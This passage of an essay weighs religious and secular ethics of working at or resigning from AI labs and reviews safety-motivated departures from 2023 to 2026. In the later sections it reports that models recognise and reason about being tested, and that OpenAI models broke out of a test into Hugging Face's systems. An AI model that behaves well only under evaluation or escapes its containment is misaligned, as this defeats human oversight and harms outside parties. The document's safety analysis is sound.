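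Lepora and Goodin also consider intention, distance and necessity, but they weigh a shared purpose alongside the other factors, while Catholic teaching forbids helping whenever the purpose is shared. The two approaches can therefore rank the same people's blame in opposite orders. Colin, the payroll engineer who is delighted by the bombing, scored about half as much blame as Ruth, who trains the model and dislikes the contract. But if Colin keeps the payroll running partly to help the bombing, a Catholic moralist would say that he must stop, whatever good the job does, while Ruth might be allowed to continue.

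### The stumbling block

Jewish law's ban on helping anyone to sin comes from Leviticus 19:14, which forbids putting a stumbling block before the blind. The rabbis took "the blind" to include people who can't see that they are about to do wrong.

The Talmud, the main compilation of rabbinic debate, discusses the limits of this ban in the tractate Avodah Zarah (6b). Rabbi Natan taught that nobody may hand a cup of wine to a nazirite, a person who has vowed not to drink any. The Talmud objects that the nazirite could pick up the cup himself. It answers that Rabbi Natan meant two people on opposite sides of a river, where the nazirite can't reach the wine and whoever passes it across makes the sin possible. If they were on the same bank, the verse would not apply.

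The rabbis therefore accepted that it matters whether the wrongdoer could have managed without you. Later authorities limited this excuse. The Tosafists, medieval commentators from France and Germany, held that helping a sinner on the same bank still breaks a lesser, rabbinic rule, though others allowed exceptions to it. Judah Rosanes, a rabbi in Ottoman Constantinople, rejected the excuse that George's older chemist used. He argued that helpers can't excuse themselves by pointing to other people who would break the same ban by helping. If ten people could each pass the wine and the law forbids all of them to, each is as guilty as if the other nine were not there.

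In the same tractate, Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, permitted the sale of incense to a merchant who might sell it on to idolaters, because the ban on stumbling blocks does not extend to those at one remove (14a). The rabbis were more cautious about weapons, and one forbade selling idolaters even iron bars, because they could forge weapons from them. Jews in later generations sold iron anyway, and Rav Ashi explained that they sold it to the Persians, who protected them (16a). A Google executive could defend the Pentagon contract in much the same way, but this would not have satisfied Mayrhofer, who, as an Austrian, feared the Pentagon's surveillance more than he valued its protection.

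### Ruth under both rules

A Catholic adviser would begin with Ruth's intention. She dislikes the army contract, and her work has other purposes, since the same training lets the model write software and explain medical results. Her cooperation is therefore material. If her manager reassigned her to adapt the model to the army's target lists, her work would have no purpose apart from the killing, and her private disapproval would no longer count in her favor.

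The adviser would then ask how close she is to the killing. She is some way off, though nearer than Colin. The adviser would also weigh her reason for staying. The servant with the ladder faced destitution if his master dismissed him, but an experienced AI researcher can usually find another good job, so her salary is a poor excuse for helping with something as grave as unlawful killing. She might have a better excuse if she has a realistic chance of getting the contract changed. Junior colleagues may assume that the contract is acceptable because she has stayed, but she could deal with this by objecting openly. The adviser would probably let her keep working on the general model for a while, provided she objects and looks for other work, but would tell her to refuse to work on the army's version.

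A rabbi would focus more on the army's options. If Ruth leaves, the company will replace her and the army will still get its model. If the company cancels the contract, the army may buy from another lab. In either case the army can get a model without her help, so only the lesser rule against assisting applies. But if her company has the only model good enough for the job and only her team can train it, the army can't get the model without them, and she must not help.

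Under Rosanes's argument, she could not count any replacement who is also bound by the ban. But many of her replacements would not be Jewish, and authorities disagree about whether the ban binds non-Jews. Abaye's ruling helps her case, since she gives the model to her employer and not to the army. The ruling on iron counts against her, because a buyer can make a general-purpose model, like an iron bar, into a weapon.

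Under the rabbinic test, Ruth's duty could change even if her own work did not. She might be forbidden to continue in March, when her lab alone leads the field, and free to continue in September, when two rivals have caught up. This seemingly odd result follows from any rule that considers what would happen anyway, including the secular arguments about replaceability. The Catholic test is more stable because it depends more on Ruth's reasons and her distance from the killing, but someone has to judge what counts as a serious enough reason, and a large salary makes it harder to judge that well.

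### Wrong trades and separate communities

Buddhist teaching on work is simpler. Right livelihood is the fifth part of the Noble Eightfold Path, the Buddha's outline of how to live. In the Vanijja Sutta, a short early text, he names five trades that lay followers should avoid: weapons, human beings, meat, intoxicants and poison. He makes no exception for traders who contribute little to the harm or whose customers could buy elsewhere.

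This is close to Williams's concern with what people spend their lives doing. The rule is hard to apply to AI because a lab that sells the same model to schools, banks and an army is in several trades at once. The Vietnamese Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh widened it in the precepts he wrote for his order, whose members were to avoid any vocation that harms people or nature and not to invest in companies that deprive others of their chance to live. An engineer who accepted this would have to consider equity as well as the job, since resigning while keeping the shares would satisfy only the part about vocation.

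Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 had Buddhist overtones, but he did not appeal to the Buddhist principle of right livelihood, which would have been hard to do because his work was meant to prevent harm. In the letter he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research on why chatbots flatter their users. He believed that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI.

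He wrote that he came to see what he must do by "holding this situation and listening as best I can". He wanted to work in a way that felt "fully in my integrity", and felt "called to writing" that would treat poetry and science as equally valid ways of knowing. He took the wording of that idea from Rob Burbea, a teacher of Buddhist meditation. He also quoted a Zen saying, "not knowing is most intimate", and thought he might study for a degree in poetry. People mocked the letter, which was easy to do.

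Many religious people would recognise this way of deciding, in which a person waits quietly until the right course becomes clear. Its weakness is that nobody else can check it. Colleagues can dispute an engineer's claim that a contract breaks the rule against selling weapons, but Sharma gave them very little to dispute. He had made a more specific case inside the company, in documents on high-risk situations and on transparency and accountability, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing them.

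Anabaptists, the radical Protestants whose descendants include the Mennonites and the Amish, dealt with wrongful work by keeping apart from it. In the Schleitheim Confession of 1527, a group of them agreed to have no fellowship with the wickedness of the world, and to give up weapons and any public office that relied on force. They accepted that God had given rulers the sword to punish the wicked, but thought Christians shouldn't hold it. An engineer who took this view could refuse military work without having to show that the Pentagon was doing anything wrong. The weakness of this view is that the believer benefits from whatever protection armed force provides while leaving other people to use it.

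The Amish apply the same idea of separation to technology. Each congregation decides which machines to allow, mainly by considering how they would affect family and community life. Many permit a shared telephone in an outdoor shed but not one in the kitchen.

Chad Whitacre, an open-source programmer who retired from tech in May 2026, wanted to be "AI Amish", which for him also meant giving up the internet. His model was "not 1780, but 1980", according to the letter that Willison (2026) quoted in *I Am Retiring from Tech to Live Offline*. He planned to keep his car and electric lights because "they don't make me into something I hate".

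Before he rejected AI, he spent three days that winter programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for more than twelve hours a day. "I was intoxicated. My family was weirded out," he wrote in February. After a long weekend away from it, he felt that he had been sharing his inner monologue with another person, and that this person was a computer system "owned by a budding megacorp". Willison, a well-known programmer, wasn't sure at first that the retirement letter was serious, but the February post persuaded him that it was.

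Whitacre's reasons resemble those of the Amish more than the joking name suggests, since he judged the tool by what it did to him and his household. Unlike the Amish, who make such decisions together and hold each other to them, he decided alone. He admired them for preserving a way of life that other people may need again some day, a reason an atheist could share. He also thought that efforts to deal with invasive technology were worthwhile even if they only partly worked, so he did not object to people who chose less drastic measures.

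### O'Callahan and God's judgement

Robert O'Callahan gave a more explicitly theological account of the choice while he was still at DeepMind. In the autumn of 2025 he spent three weeks visiting the company's offices around the world and asking colleagues about mass unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction. Most of them thought AI that could replace people in general was coming fast. They doubted it would be good for humanity overall, but they considered it inevitable and thought "we'll probably do it better" than whoever else would build it. He met no one who was strongly confident of avoiding disaster, and no one who raised the subject before he did.

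That November, O'Callahan wrote that resigning was "something I consider almost every day". He thought everyone at the company should weigh how much they were improving the future against their "personal culpability for accelerating AI progress". He added that God would certainly weigh it, which made the argument that someone else would do the work "rather less forceful for us believers".

He did not spell out why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If somebody else would have built the same system, the world is no worse for what the engineer did. But a God who judges individuals also considers what this engineer did and why, and a willing replacement doesn't change that. Williams reached a similar conclusion without appealing to God. Believers also expect to answer to a judge who can't be misled, which makes the question harder to put off. O'Callahan still thought that results mattered,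 since he weighed the good a person does against their guilt, so his view weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work but doesn't rule it out.

He stayed at that point because his work was "quite far removed from AI capability improvements" and would probably add only to computing capacity, over a relatively long period. This argument from remote cooperation is weaker than it looks, because better chips eventually help every model that runs on them, so work on them can be both remote and important. The long delay is also little comfort to someone who fears what AI will become, since the chips may arrive just when the dangerous systems do.

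O'Callahan asked several colleagues whether Google would copy OpenAI's plan to offer erotic chat, and some said they would quit if it did. Unexpectedly, this was a clearer limit for them than the threats to human existence. The doctrine of cooperation helps to explain the difference. An engineer who builds an erotic chatbot knows what the product is and has a direct part in it. Extinction would be the uncertain result of many people's work over several years, so each of them can think of their own part as remote.

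He ended with a verse from the Book of Esther. In the story, Mordecai urges his cousin Esther, a Jewish queen of Persia, to risk her life by asking the king to spare the Jews. He tells her that if she keeps silent, deliverance will come from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. He thinks she must act even though she is replaceable. The story also supports staying, because Esther can plead with the king only from inside the palace, and Mordecai suggests that she may have become queen "for such a time as this".

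O'Callahan urged colleagues to push for strong national and international regulation, or at least to weaken Google's resistance to it. He left a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, in an office reading area. But when he nearly got the chance to speak to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, at a social event, he did not pursue it because, he wrote, "I was too much of a coward."

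In July 2026 O'Callahan signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Some critics thought the signers were promoting their employers' products or hoping for rules that would hurt competitors. *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) answered that every signer he knew was sincere. He suspected such critics were partly afraid, since it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious, and he wrote that the signers do believe it and "it is disturbing."

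O'Callahan left two months later, citing his faith and the pace of AI. On his blog, *Eyes Above The Waves*, he dated his farewell email to Thursday 24 September and his resignation to the next day (O'Callahan, 2026). He had cited the remoteness of his work as a reason to stay "for now", but had said he would need to keep reconsidering. On 7 October he published a post on what New Zealand should do about AI, in answer to friends who felt powerless. He thought people could do a lot, as individuals and as a country, and named the church community as another place to ask what to do.

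### The calling to stay

Protestants have a long tradition of treating ordinary work as a calling from God, which gives a believer a reason to stay in a compromised trade. Martin Luther applied this idea to soldiers in *Whether Soldiers, Too, Can Be Saved* (1526) and thought that a Christian could fight for a living. Luther wrote that a soldier who knows for certain that his lord's war is unjust must refuse to serve, even if he loses his pay and others call him a coward, but that he should obey if he doesn't know and can't find out.

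Few engineers are certain that their lab is doing wrong, so Luther's rule would keep most of them in their jobs. But the rule suited a soldier who knew little about his lord's quarrel and owed him obedience. Doubt is a weaker excuse for an AI researcher, who knows more about the dangers than almost anyone outside the company and owes an employer much less than a subject owed a prince.

Brydon Eastman's account shows how a sense of calling can influence an engineer inside a lab. Eastman, an applied mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2022, a few weeks before it released ChatGPT. He worked on post-training, the stage at which engineers teach a model which answers are good. While there, he faced a dilemma over whether to challenge the company on an issue that Christianity Today's *Meet the Christian Engineers Helping to Shape AI* does not name. He went into one of the office's nap rooms, turned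 off the lights and prayed for an hour and a half.

He came out sure that God wanted him to raise it, and posted his thoughts on Slack, the company's messaging system, where everybody could read them. He remembers thinking, "This will probably cost me my equity," but it didn't. He described the confrontation to the magazine as "following Jesus". He said the post "caused some people to change some decisions" and things turned out all right. He later left for Thinking Machines, a new AI company whose projects he found more "philosophically aligned" with his own views.

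Eastman was speaking to a sympathetic reporter, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much he achieved without knowing what the issue was. But he did think he might lose his job over it. People can easily find a calling in a job that pays very well, and their claim is more believable when they think they are risking the job to follow it.

Eastman also answered "someone else will" very differently from O'Callahan. Even if he were completely convinced that humanity shouldn't develop AI, he said, "as an individual there's no way I could stop it." O'Callahan would presumably agree, but he thinks God will still ask what the individual did, which Eastman didn't address in that remark. Eastman concentrates on the character of the models, which an engineer can change. He learned at a small Christian university in Ontario that technology isn't neutral. "We're imbuing particular values in these models,"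 he said. He finds this obvious, but it sometimes surprises secular engineers and Christians who trained at secular institutions.

His old professor there, Derek Schuurman, has written a field guide to technology for Christian engineers. Christianity Today quotes him as saying that a person's whole life is a response to God and that Christ's lordship extends to engineering. On this view, leaving the industry to people without such beliefs would be a kind of desertion. But he also warns of the work's temptations, including pride in prestigious projects and the self-reliance that high pay encourages.

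In a message to the Builders AI Forum in Rome in November 2025, Pope Leo XIV wrote that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation and that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". He asked builders to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work, and to develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. He asks a lot of engineers, but he assumes that they will be working on AI.

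Leo then devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. He signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Vatican's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives the letter's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending just wages and workers' associations. He wanted to reform the factories and did not tell Catholics to leave them, and signing the new letter on the anniversary suggests a similar approach to AI.

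The Church has taken a firmer position on weapons that kill without a human decision. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, repeated Pope Francis's call to ban them and his view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also made human dignity the standard by which developers, owners and users should judge AI. A Catholic engineer whose employer began work on such weapons would have clear grounds to refuse to take part. For most other jobs at a lab, the engineer would have to return to Alphonsus's questions about intention, closeness and reasons.

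A sense of calling also keeps other Christians in the field. Kenya Andrews, a computer scientist who studies bias in medical algorithms, thought about leaving her doctorate for an easier programming job, but felt that God wanted her to continue. She connects her research with the commandment to love one's neighbour. She faced less of a conflict than somebody at a lab because she worked at a university, where she had time to think about who an algorithm might harm. Richard Zhang, an engineer at DeepMind, says "we're called to be excellent" and worries that Christians who try to avoid burnout will stop working hard.

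The idea of a calling can also help people leave. Hunter Guy, who runs an educational technology company and mentors professionals at a Chicago church, thinks people who disagree with a project must ask themselves, "When do I walk away?" She tells them that "calling doesn't end when your job does". Her advice is meant for people who may find it hard to resign, even when they should, because they believe God put them in a particular job. David Kucher, another of the engineers Christianity Today interviewed, left one company because its product seemed to him purely about profit, and now works at a start-up where he thinks he is building something better.

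### Why doctrinal departures are rare

Very few people are known to have left an AI lab strictly because of religious doctrine. Of the eighteen people named in the table of departures, only O'Callahan gave his religion as a reason, and he appealed to God's judgement and his own conscience rather than to a church's ruling on which jobs are forbidden. Sharma used spiritual language but cited no doctrine. Eastman went to another AI company, and Whitacre did not leave a lab. Erin Maus, the Unitarian Universalist engineer who won an exemption from using AI, kept her job.

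Labs may simply employ few devout people. The engineers who spoke to Christianity Today in 2025 knew hardly any other Christians at work, and Zhang's network, Global Christians in AI, had about 250 subscribers. This may be changing. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Christianity has spread from a few famous investors to ordinary technology workers, who go to meetups and other events, some to network and others because AI has raised questions for them. People who come to church because AI has unsettled them might be more likely to object to their work than those who have always kept their faith and work separate, but it is too early to tell.

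Some engineers may also hide their religious objections. Guy said that faith is "still kind of off-limits" in technology companies, so a believer who resigns over military contracts has good reason to leave religion out of the resignation letter and give reasons that secular colleagues will accept. More engineers have therefore probably left for religious reasons than have said so in their letters, though there is no way to say how many more.

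The doctrines themselves probably also keep down the number who leave. Apart from the Anabaptist one, they were made for people who have to earn a living among sinners, and they give wide latitude to someone who doesn't share the employer's purpose and works at some distance from the harm. Using them well takes time and advice, and Christian engineers told the magazine they were short of both. They worked such long hours that they often couldn't pray through a major question before they had to act on it. Several had looked for an older Christian in AI to advise them and hadn't found one.

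## The view that one should leave in order to warn the public

Some people would say that an engineer who thinks an AI lab is endangering the public should resign mainly in order to say so. By contrast, a person who resigns because they think the work is sinful or makes them complicit has achieved their aim even if nobody learns why. Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, and Williams and O'Callahan need not think less of his departure for that. Those who think the purpose of resigning is to warn the public would say that his departure lost most of its value because he kept silent, even though he was forced to.

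### Why an insider's word might count

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind argued for such warnings in an open letter, which Platformer discusses in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They wrote that the labs know a lot about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They argued that until governments supervise the labs properly, employees are among the few who can hold the labs to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies. Whistleblower laws helped little because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

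This explains why insiders should speak, but not why they should leave first. One reason to leave is that an employer can control what its staff publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Someone who has left and owns no shares is also harder to dismiss, because they don't gain financially from what people believe about the product. Listeners may discount an employee who says the product is safe, because the employee profits if people believe it. They may also discount an employee who says the product could end the world, since that can sound like a boast about how powerful it is.

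People who leave can offer the public three kinds of testimony:

- new facts about what the lab has done or what its models can do;
- an expert's estimate of the danger;
- a report of what colleagues believe in private.

Once outsiders have checked a new fact, it no longer matters who told them. An estimate is only as good as the judgement behind it, and engineers can give one without resigning. Nolan recalls that in 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers for their estimates, and the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A report of what colleagues privately believe is most useful when they say something different in public, and those colleagues can confirm or deny it.

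### From Hinton to Adler, 2023 to 2025

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He was correcting the New York Times, which had implied that he left to criticise Google, and he added that the company had "acted very responsibly".

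Hinton's estimate of when AI would become smarter than people drew attention partly because he had changed it. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He had noticed that chatbots with perhaps a trillion connections seemed to hold far more knowledge than a person, whose brain has about a hundred trillion, so they might have a better way of learning. Many copies of one model can also learn different things and share them at once, which people can't do.

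None of this depended on Google's secrets, and Hinton could have reached the same view at a university. Leaving only made it easier for him to speak and for others to believe him. He told the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. The older chemist in George's case offered the same excuse before the work was done.

A year later, people leaving OpenAI were criticising the company itself. Jan Leike helped lead a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time"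 (The American Bazaar).

A complaint about priorities is hard for outsiders to check, but Leike also disclosed that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. People could compare this with the share OpenAI had publicly promised. Within a week, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI the month before and was willing to give up his shares so that he would remain free to criticise it. He supplied all three kinds of testimony. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. He also put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent.

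Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't explain every resignation from OpenAI's safety staff, but he suspected that most of those who left agreed with him that the company was "fairly close" to human-level AI and not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. According to Nolan (2025), he also said that nearly half of the employees who once worked on long-term risks had left.

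Nobody can verify the most alarming claim in Kokotajlo's testimony, a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe, and many experts would put the chance far lower. Microsoft's test in India seems to have hurt no one, but the company bypassed a safeguard it had agreed to, and the public would probably not have known if Kokotajlo had kept quiet.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years. When he announced his departure the following January, he called the race to human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings. He wrote that no lab knew how to make such an AI reliably pursue what people want, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find out in time. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be careful would feel pressure to hurry, because others could cut corners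 to catch up.

Adler's announcement contained an estimate without a number and no new facts about OpenAI, but it changed what a listener might want done. Leike's criticism, if correct, meant that OpenAI needed better priorities or that its safety researchers needed a better employer, and he soon joined Anthropic. Those remedies might not be enough if Adler was right, because a lab with better priorities might just fall behind, and a researcher who moved to one would still be in the race.

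### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, in the week that it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had been a researcher there for two years, working partly on how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, she warned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no hidden motive, and that advertisers could now use those confidences to manipulate them. She did not object to advertising as such, and she acknowledged that OpenAI needed money.

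She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow the rules it had announced, including keeping them separate from ChatGPT's answers. But she thought that once the company depended on the revenue, it would have strong reasons to relax those rules. She compared it to Facebook, which had weakened its early promises about privacy. She suggested alternatives, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access for everyone else.

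This was a forecast about incentives. Hitzig is an economist who had worked on pricing, so she was well qualified to make it, but an economist outside OpenAI could have made much the same argument. Her essay revealed little about the company's internal plans, and she cited press reports for her claim that it already tried to increase daily use of ChatGPT. Readers could check her forecast more easily than Adler's, because they would see within a few years whether the rules had changed.

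### Jacob Coxon

By September 2026 such warnings were familiar. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or collective statement over safety from the leading labs since 2023. Most of the best-known people to leave had worked on safety or policy, but Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic.

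"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic on X on 8 September. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Better-informed employees could remedy the problem at OpenAI, but the complaint about Anthropic was more troubling because its staff already knew what Coxon wanted OpenAI's to learn and were still racing.

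He explained this by saying they believed that no rival would be as responsible as Anthropic, so the best chance of a safe superintelligence was for Anthropic to build it first. This theory isn't obviously wrong, but racing may not reduce the risk even if Anthropic is the more careful company. Suppose that Anthropic would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10 per cent if it took its time and 20 per cent if it raced, and that its main rival's figures are 30 and 40. If Anthropic drops out and the rival takes its time, the risk is 30 per cent. If both race and are equally likely to win, the risk is the average of 20 and 40, which is also 30.

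But if a third company would keep the rival hurrying anyway, the risk stays near 40 per cent even if Anthropic drops out, and Anthropic may do better to remain. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped. Coxon suspected people of exaggerating this. In an interview the next day, he said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pressing ahead, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

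Anthropic's history also counts against the theory. Its founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Whatever good they have done since, their departure gave OpenAI another strong competitor. A researcher who thinks the race is the main danger would want to know how much faster OpenAI has moved because Anthropic exists, but nobody can measure that with confidence.

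Coxon also thought that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to develop something this dangerous, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This objection would stand even if racing did reduce the risk, because a lab could calculate correctly and still have no right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of misconduct. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip some oversight. He called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. These admissions make him a more believable witness, since an angrier person would have left them out. They also mean that his charge that Anthropic is irresponsible rests on its taking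 part in the race and on his prediction of where the race will lead. Anthropic had recently said that it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted, and his four months there gave him little time to see whether it did.

Coxon reported few new facts. He said that models now know when people are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The labs had already published examples of this. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Coxon also wrote that progress in areas such as hacking was not slowing. As a pretraining researcher he was well placed to judge that, but he gave no data.

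Coxon mainly testified to what his colleagues believed. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." This belief was already public. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and O'Callahan had published his gloomy survey of DeepMind colleagues ten months before. But many people had assumed that executives exaggerated the danger to impress investors, which an outsider couldn't rule out. Someone who had worked with them could say whether they talked the same way in private.

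Two of his colleagues backed him up within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is about as strong as confirmation of a private belief can be, although Hubinger's timeframe is more than twice as long as the few years Coxon mentioned.

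Confirming that people hold a belief doesn't make it true. Anthropic attracts researchers who already worry about superintelligence, and they discuss it with one another, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The Next Web points out that many serious researchers think the danger is far smaller, and that some put it at practically zero. Coxon established the narrower but still important point that the companies are building something that many of their own experts sincerely think might kill everyone.

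That finding would matter to a government even if the experts were mistaken. If an aircraft manufacturer's engineers privately expected its planes to crash, a regulator would want to know before anyone had established whether they were right.

Coxon had unusually little to gain from saying this. None of his Anthropic shares had vested, and he pointed out that he could no longer profit from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, but telling the public that a company's staff don't understand what they are doing would be an odd way to promote it, even if talk of all-powerful AI could raise the value of those shares.

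Leaving the industry altogether also fitted Coxon's argument. He had already moved to a lab with a better reputation for safety and found the same race there. A third lab would have been no improvement, and it would have given him a new employer to protect, so people could have read his criticism as an attack on a competitor. Leike's criticism of OpenAI became open to that reading once he worked for Anthropic, though he had made it before he joined. Coxon also urged others at the labs to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and that advice would have been awkward if he had been starting at another lab himself.

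### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than a month later and made a more practical complaint. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

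He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But he said OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), and he thought it was not taking the care the work needed. He blamed the company's culture more than any lack of rules.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable. The method works well when each failure is small and the company can repair the damage, as when a chatbot gives a few users bad recipes. If one failure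 could be a disaster, the company can't wait for it to happen to learn what to fix.

Robinson's example was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing what its models could do in a controlled setting. Because the testing itself caused the failure, a lab can't answer Robinson's example by promising to test more before each release.

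He wanted the labs to learn from nuclear power stations, where engineers plan slowly and add layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. If each of three such layers fails once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a million times.

It is hard to make safeguards independent even in a power station. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators as well as the equipment that cooled them. Independence may be harder to achieve with AI, because a model that can get around one restriction may be able to get around the next. Nuclear engineers also know the physics of what they are containing, whereas AI researchers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Parnas's doubts about missile-defence software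 apply here, since engineers can't plan for every state of a system they don't fully understand. Robinson's comparison is a good argument for going more slowly, but it doesn't show that nuclear engineers could make a superintelligence safe.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models as they run. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, the company shelved a launch because the model had failed its safety tests, which is some evidence that its checks can stop a product. Robinson could answer that a careful company would have found the problem long before the launch.

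The incident at Hugging Face was already public when Robinson wrote, so his essay is more useful as an expert's judgement than as a source of new facts. His judgement was better informed than most, because he was assessing a process he had helped to run a dozen times, while Hinton was judging a whole technology and Adler a whole industry. Robinson also asked for different things than Coxon did. A company could adopt most of his advice without leaving the race, although it would probably have to accept coming second.

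### What leaving frees people to say

Of these seven people, Leike and Kokotajlo, who both left in 2024, supplied the clearest new facts. The later warnings consist mainly of estimates, arguments and reports of belief. One likely reason is that confidentiality agreements usually continue after the job ends. Sharma, for example, still couldn't share his internal documents after he left Anthropic. People who resign are therefore least free to share the information that would be most valuable, which may partly explain why critics find some of these warnings vague.

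A California law that took effect in January 2026 removes part of this difficulty. It bars the leading AI developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with power to act. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. Because the law protects people while they are still employed, somebody with a specific and serious fact to report may do better to report it before resigning.

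Estimates and beliefs are easier to share from inside, at least at some labs. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while publishing a higher estimate of the danger than most outsiders would give and saying that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. O'Callahan blogged about his fears for ten months while working at DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Brundage described OpenAI as more restrictive, so how much freedom a person gains by resigning depends a good deal on the employer.

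Resigning does add credibility, because listeners no longer have to wonder whether a salary has influenced what they hear. But it also cuts the person off from new information. Coxon can describe the models that Anthropic was training in the summer of 2026, but within a year that knowledge will be badly out of date, while Hubinger will have seen their successors.

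## The view that one should stay and argue, or refuse only certain tasks

Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, and he still works at Anthropic. Many people at the AI labs have likewise stayed, accepting that the danger is real but expecting to do more about it as employees than by leaving. Others keep their jobs and refuse only the work they object to, which employers in the United States must sometimes allow.

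### What a person can do from inside

An employee who stays can object before the company makes a decision and can object again later, while an employee can resign only once. Brydon Eastman, an OpenAI engineer, says that his post on the company's messaging system led some people to change their decisions. People outside OpenAI could not have raised the same objection because they did not know about the issue.

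Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has defended staying in a company to influence its decisions. Turner quotes what Hassabis told his biographer in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning dependent on binding structures rather than on anyone's good character. He later tried to get DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Google refused. He then decided to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety issue came up.

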